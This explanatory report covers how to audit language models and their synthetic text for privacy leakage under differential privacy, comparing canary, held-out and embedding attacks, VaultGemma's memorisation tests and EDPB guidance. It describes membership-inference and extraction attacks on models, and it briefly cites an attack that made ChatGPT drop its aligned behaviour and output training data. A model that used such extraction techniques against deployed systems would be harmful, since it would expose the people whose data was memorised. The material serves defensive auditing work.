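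For verbatim strings in the fine-tuned Finance text, the paper reports that 58% of matches came from training records but puts the lower limit on that share at 83%. The formula cannot produce a limit above the observed share, so either the paper contains an error or the researchers changed how they counted matches. The paper also allows for δ by lowering the bound by at most 2δ. Steinke and colleagues needed a much larger correction for one-run audits, so a bound just above a claimed (ε, δ) would be weak evidence of a violation.

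### Records that a language model has rewritten

A hospital might skip fine-tuning and ask a commercial language model to rewrite each letter without names or copied sentences. This method is common but has no privacy guarantee. *Phantoms and Disclosures* tested it on six datasets with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and the instructions did not prevent leaks. In the rewritten LinkedIn job postings, the audit found 121 rare personal details, 116 from training records and five from held-out ones.

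The synthetic text also leaked information through paraphrase. A rewritten comment about Colombian football clubs and drug money shared few phrases with the original but kept its argument and the names of the people and clubs. To detect such cases, the researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored each record by its similarity to the closest synthetic text. This attack reached an AUC of 0.93 on the newspaper comments and 0.86 on tweets, with lower bounds on ε of 5.3 and 5.0, respectively.

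These bounds probably understate the leak, because even an attack that made no mistakes would need about 600 guesses to show an ε of 5.3. The result is unsurprising, since each rewritten comment has one original and is supposed to keep its meaning. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, mixes the influence of many records, and the same embedding test on fine-tuned text gave bounds of 0.2 to 1.0.

The researchers also ran the bigram attack with planted canaries on the rewritten data. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on all six datasets. An auditor who relied on it alone would have missed nearly all the leakage in the comments, because rewriting changes word pairs but keeps the meaning.

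### Text from models trained with DP

When Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 8, the bigram attack's AUC fell to 0.48 on SST-2, 0.52 on AG News and 0.49 on SNLI, which is no better than guessing. The synthetic text remained useful. A classifier trained on the synthetic film reviews was 91.6% accurate, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

This was a weak test of the guarantee. It used the unlikely canaries with no natural opening, for which the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.65 even without DP. On SNLI, the attack had almost no signal even without DP. Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 allows an AUC of up to 0.88 for a record that appears once, and more for one that appears 12 times, as the canaries did in this experiment.

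The DP experiments in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* audit only the model, not text that it generated. The team trained Gemma3 1B with one copy of each canary and very little noise (σ = 1/256). The proven μ was about 13,000. On the more realistic assumption that each record took part in five steps, it was about 570, which still gives practically no protection. The audit measured a μ above 1.35, the team's threshold for worrying leakage, only with canaries written by a language model. An auditor using any of the older kinds of canary would have found little wrong with the model.

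Only the held-out method provides evidence about natural records. The table gives the method's match counts for text generated by models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10. Panorama contains posts and articles by invented people, and Panorama+ contains structured profiles of the same people.

| Dataset | Kind of detail | Matches from training records | Matches from held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
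| Finance | Personal details | 15 | 11 |
| Finance | Verbatim strings | 7,269 | 6,424 |
| Panorama | Personal details | 1 | 2 |
| Panorama | Verbatim strings | 38 | 35 |
| Panorama+ | Either | 0 | 0 |

All the lower bounds on ε were zero. Without the control, the thousands of verbatim matches in Finance would look like a massive breach. But so many of them came from the same documents that the bound is as loose as it would be for about 280 independent matches, and a small leak could go unnoticed.

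*Phantoms and Disclosures* concludes that disclosures under DP-SGD are indistinguishable from phantoms. That is a fair reading of the results on two of the datasets, but the planted-canary result conflicts with it on the third, Panorama+. The synthetic profiles from the DP-SGD model contained no rare detail from either half of the dataset, so the held-out test had nothing to count and gave no result, which is different from a result of zero. The bigram attack with planted canaries had an AUC of 0.56 there, which was statistically significant.

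The canary signal doesn't show a violation either. An AUC of 0.56 corresponds to a μ of about 0.2, while Gaussian noise at ε = 10 allows about 2. However, the AUC was also 0.56 without DP, which is odd because the noise should have weakened a real trace. A chance difference between the planted and unplanted canaries that affected both experiments could explain this. Repeating the experiment with a new random choice of canaries would help settle the question.

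### What each design leaves untested

A canary audit measures how much the canaries leak, so the hospital has to decide how similar they are to its patients' letters. In the Enron experiment, real emails leaked less than canaries written by a language model, so an audit with the strongest canaries may overstate the risk for a typical letter. Because the experiment compared canaries with ordinary emails, it is weak evidence about the hospital's most unusual patient, whose letter could be easier to detect than any canary.

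Planting canaries also changes the training data. Large numbers of high-temperature canaries made the Enron model worse at predicting held-out emails and made its synthetic emails more like the canaries. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training two models in the same way, one with canaries for the audit and one without for generating the data. This assumes that the canaries do not change the privacy properties of training, and it doubles the training costs. The Google team prefers to plant the canaries in the model that the hospital will use, so that the audit covers the training run that produced it.

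Generating the 100,000 emails took 800 chip-hours on the team's hardware, while training the attack model added only 128, about as much as fine-tuning the original model. Bigram counting takes far less computation, but it misses influence that doesn't show up in word pairs.

The held-out method has no canaries to distort the data, but it finds only the kinds of leakage its detectors cover. A woman's age, village and hepatitis C diagnosis can together identify her in a letter, even if each appears in hundreds of other letters. A filter that keeps only details found in one record would discard all three. The embedding test may catch such combinations when a synthetic letter resembles hers as a whole. Details that several records share are also hard to test, because the researchers found fewer matches for them and the bounds became looser.

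A hospital that uses this method has to split its letters by patient. Otherwise, a patient's phone number can occur in both the training half and the held-out half, and the strictest version of the test drops it from the count. The method also keeps half of the records out of training, unless the hospital already has a randomly chosen validation set. In that case, the hospital can audit a model it has already trained, which a canary audit cannot do.

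The two kinds of control can be combined. *Phantoms and Disclosures* added canaries to both halves of its data and repeated the audit on text from models fine-tuned without DP. The AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.55 on Panorama and stayed at 0.63 on Finance. The paper did not try the attack model on its data, and the Google team did not try a held-out test on natural emails, so it is unclear which method would detect more in the hospital's letters.

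## Evidence for releasing a model or a dataset

A hospital with a trained generator can publish the model, let outsiders query it, or publish only a batch of synthetic letters. Before release, it can run a model audit, which attacks the generator, or a data audit, which attacks one batch of its output.

### Choosing between the two audits

A data audit suits a hospital that publishes 100,000 synthetic letters but does not release the model. An attacker who knows how a patient's letter began cannot prompt the model to finish it and can only search the published text. A data audit gives the simulated attacker the same access. It also works for any generation method, whereas a model audit needs a privately trained model to attack, which Private Evolution and methods that add noise at inference do not produce.

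The result of a data audit applies only to the batch tested. If the hospital publishes another 100,000 letters in the spring, the auditor has to attack both batches together, because outsiders will have both. *Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (2026) suggests that leakage grows more slowly than the number of releases, but its analysis treats the generator's output as approximately Gaussian, so the combined batches still need to be tested.

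A model audit assumes a stronger attacker, who can sample letters from the model and so do everything a reader of the letters can do. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it whenever a model can pass a stringent audit and still generate good enough data. The hospital can then generate as many letters as it likes without a new audit. The researchers concede that this attacker may be too strong, since a weakness in the model may never appear in its text. In the Enron experiment, for example, the same kind of canary was much easier to detect in the model than in the emails.

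A DP proof for a model covers any number of letters generated from it, because generating them is post-processing. An audit result gives weaker support for releasing unlimited letters, because an auditor tries only some of the possible attacks on the model. Meeus and colleagues found canaries that were hard to detect in the model but easy to detect in its text, so a data audit of the first batch is still worthwhile after a model has passed.

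Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that anonymity claims should always rest on the model. They write that until about 2022, synthetic data companies typically used a model to make one dataset and then discarded it. Many now sell access to the model, and customers can request unlimited rows or rows of a chosen kind, such as women over 100 with malaria. Testing one dataset gives little evidence about the privacy of such a product. Their argument is weaker for a hospital that publishes one batch and deletes the model, but a model kept on a server can be stolen or put to a new use.

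### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open language model trained with DP from the start. It has one billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The software samples batches the way the accounting assumes, which avoids the shuffling problem.

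The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Someone whose blog fills 20 sequences has a much weaker guarantee than ε = 2. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For seven copies in seven sequences, the general group privacy rule gives an ε of 14 and a δ of about 0.0001.

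Google also tested the model for memorisation. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared the model's continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. A continuation counted as memorised if it matched exactly or differed by at most 10%. Google found memorisation in every non-private Gemma model and none in VaultGemma.

The non-private results show that the test can detect ordinary memorisation, so it would probably have exposed a serious fault such as missing noise. But zero matches in a million samples are consistent with a true rate of up to three in a million. The training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so tens of thousands could still be extractable, though this figure is rough because the team spread its samples evenly across the sources. The test also cannot detect a paraphrase, a single leaked fact or a membership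 signal.

It also does not check the value of ε. For a continuation that is practically impossible to guess, the reconstruction limit κ*e*^ε is negligible at both ε = 2 and ε = 20, so a model with a far weaker guarantee could have passed.

The privacy guarantee reduced VaultGemma's quality. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. But the guarantee covers VaultGemma's pretraining data, whereas DP fine-tuning of an ordinary public model does not protect the data that model was pretrained on.

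### The same epsilon with different leakage

Hu, Wu and colleagues (*Empirical Privacy Variance*, 2025) tested whether language models with the same (ε, δ) guarantee leak similar amounts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 on profiles of invented authors, with ε from 1 to 16. For each ε, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They discarded models that achieved less than 90% of the best improvement in quality.

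The test on the emails was to find the shortest prompt that made a model produce a secret such as a phone number. The test on the profiles was whether a model could name the genre an author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2 named the right genre for more than 80% of authors, while others revealed almost nothing. The gap between versions was wider for larger models, larger datasets and larger values of ε.

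These results do not violate DP. The privacy unit was one text, and paraphrases had quadrupled the dataset in this example. A genre that appears in four texts has a guarantee of only about ε = 32, and genres are fairly easy to guess. The important finding is the gap between models with the same ε of 8.

Increasing the batch size, number of steps or learning rate increased leakage. The learning rate had the largest effect and the batch size the smallest, so for a fixed amount of computation, large batches and few steps leaked less than small batches and many steps. The usual advice for improving a DP model's quality is to increase all three, so a developer who tunes only for quality at a fixed ε will tend to choose a leaky model. Hu and colleagues propose rules for choosing among models of acceptable quality without measuring their leakage. The models chosen by these rules were closer to the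 least leaky option than the highest-quality models were.

If a regulator tests one model trained at ε = 8 and finds little leakage, that does not show that ε = 8 is safe for other models. A hospital might train a model at ε = 4 with a higher learning rate and leak more. The lower ε gives a tighter limit on worst-case leakage, but at these values the limit is so loose that actual leakage can vary widely below it.

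An audit may not reveal the difference either. Hu and colleagues measured an empirical ε for each model with an existing black-box method based on the model's loss on planted text. This estimate had almost no correlation with the leakage of secrets (rank correlation −0.13), but its correlation with the models' quality was −0.71. They could not tell whether the audit was too loose or whether the true ε of the final model is only weakly related to the memorisation of phone numbers.

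Reporting the whole trade-off curve, or μ where it applies, would give readers more information than a single (ε, δ) pair. Three simulated training runs all had ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, but their curves differed because they had different numbers of steps. However, the standard accounting ignores the learning rate, the setting that mattered most in these experiments, so even the full curve doesn't reflect it.

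### Does familiar text leak more?

A public model may have been pretrained on text very similar to the private records, and the ε for fine-tuning does not account for this. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data are public, on familiar text (books, code and emails from the same sources as the pretraining data) and unfamiliar text (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles).

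The study compared four ways of adapting the model: training all its weights, training only its last layer, LoRA, and prefix tuning, which learns a prefix to the input. The attacker trained a second model in the same way on other records from the same dataset and compared the two models' predictions. The table gives the average AUC of this attack.

| Method | Familiar text, ε = 8 | Familiar text, ε = 0.1 | Unfamiliar text, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar text, ε = 0.1 |
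|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that familiar text leaks more, even if the model never saw the exact records, and that LoRA protects most consistently. They recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection.

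The figures at ε = 0.1 are too high to accept as they stand. If δ is negligible and members are chosen at random, no attack can have an expected AUC above 0.525 at that ε. Several of the averages are far above this, and for two of the methods, raising ε 80-fold made little difference on familiar text. The training code might be faulty, or the members might differ from the non-members in some way unrelated to training, for instance because they come from the same documents.

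The benchmark's canary test supports the second explanation. It ranks a planted secret among 256 that were not planted, and gives 8 points if the model assigns the planted one the highest probability. A random ranking would average 1.44 points, which is about what Marek and colleagues measured at ε = 0.1. The membership results are therefore weak evidence about how much the adapted models leak, and the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar text needs repeating with a random split. A simpler attack, which used the public model for comparison, showed a smaller gap at ε = 8, with average AUCs of 0.55 and 0.51.

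### Training after the audit

If the hospital trains its generator further on public data, the DP guarantee still holds because this is post-processing, but the audit result may no longer hold. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that later steps such as alignment (training a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests) can change what an attack finds.

Alignment can also hide memorised text without removing it. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an attack that made ChatGPT abandon its aligned behaviour and output gigabytes of its training data. An auditor who tested only the aligned model with ordinary prompts could have missed this memorisation. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise generating synthetic data directly from the model that passed the audit, with no further training. A hospital that publishes the model's weights cannot stop others from training them further, so it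 has to rely more on its privacy proof.

Fine-tuning with DP does not remove what the model memorised during pretraining. Marek and colleagues counted the pretraining passages that Pythia 1B could still reproduce word for word after private adaptation. The count often stayed above 460 for three of the adaptation methods, while prefix tuning reduced it to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

They propose auditing a fine-tuned model for both its pretraining data and its fine-tuning data. A patient's story might appear in the pretraining data, in the hospital letters used for fine-tuning, or in both, and an attacker who has the public model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. The released model could pass an audit of the letters alone and still reproduce the story from its pretraining data.

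### What official guidance asks for

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital has a strong reason to claim that its model or dataset is anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advises national authorities on when to accept that claim for an AI model. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

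The EDPB expects authorities to consider direct access to the model, and it allows them to demand less testing of an internal model than of a public one. It lists DP among the measures that count in a developer's favour but does not specify a value of ε. It also lists membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks as suitable tests, and adds that passing them is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Because the standard covers every person, an average AUC close to 0.5 is not enough to meet it.

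The rules for datasets are changing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft from July 2026, with a consultation period ending on 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the final version will replace the 2014 opinion whose criteria the EDPB applied to AI models in 2024.

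Under the draft, data count as anonymous if nobody relevant can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. If the data fail one of these criteria, the organisation must investigate further before calling them anonymous. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If the hospital gives letters to one research institute that acts independently, whether they are anonymous for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying patients. If the hospital publishes the letters, it has to consider everyone the release is meant for. The EDPB cites a court case in which a press release had to be safe against identification by investigative journalists.

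In March 2025, Near and colleagues completed guidelines on judging DP claims for the US agency NIST. The guidelines arrange the things to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" but set no pass mark. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that researchers and regulators have not agreed on a safe ε or a tolerable attack success rate, and that many real deployments use an ε between 1 and 20. A hospital therefore has to justify the ε and attack success rate it accepts.

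### What an audit report should state

The table shows what a report might contain if the hospital fine-tuned a language model on letters from 100,000 patients and used canaries in a single training run. The figures are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Release | 100,000 synthetic letters. The model stays in the hospital. |
| Claimed guarantee | ε = 8 and δ = 0.000003, for adding or removing one patient, with the full trade-off curve attached |
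| Privacy unit | One patient, with at most six letters each |
| Earlier uses of the records | Two releases at ε = 2 each |
| Training settings | Batch size, steps, learning rate, noise, sampling method and number of settings tried |
| Attacker | Sees the final model and its outputs, but not the intermediate models |
| Canaries | 1,000 invented letters, of which a random half went into training, six copies of each |
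| Runs and guesses | One training run and 100 guesses, with the number fixed in advance |
| Result | 90 guesses right, so ε is at least 1.6 with 95% confidence |
| Highest result possible | 3.5 |
| Check on the audit | A copy trained without noise gave 100 right guesses out of 100 |

Readers can see from the highest possible result that this audit could never have refuted the claim of ε = 8, which would take about 8,900 guesses without an error. A report that gave only the 1.6 might suggest that the audit had confirmed a comfortable margin.

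Each canary appears six times because a patient can contribute up to six letters. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend at least as many copies as the limit for one person, and more if the hospital wants to test secrets that a family or a ward might share. They also suggest using several sets of canaries, including realistic ones, which are more convincing to patients and regulators. If the hospital had already trained the model and had to use held-out records instead of canaries, the report should say so. Haney and colleagues found that using held-out records severely limits the attacks an auditor can model.

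The entry for earlier uses matters because the guarantee covers only one training run. Adding up the three releases gives a total ε of 12 for a patient who was in all of them. Test runs on the private records to choose a learning rate also use up privacy budget, but researchers often leave them out of the total, as Hu and colleagues did. Ponomareva and colleagues want organisations to publish a list of every such compromise with the data.

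The EDPB also expects records of who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with any remaining risks that users of the model should know about. A dated report is useful because attacks improve, so a release that passed testing in 2024 might fail against an attack from 2026.

No set of attacks can show that a model is "incapable" of reconstructing realistic sensitive data, though Ponomareva and colleagues suggest telling readers outside the field that tests have shown this. The hospital could instead write that its auditors planted 500 invented letters, gave the model the opening of each one and recovered none of the endings.
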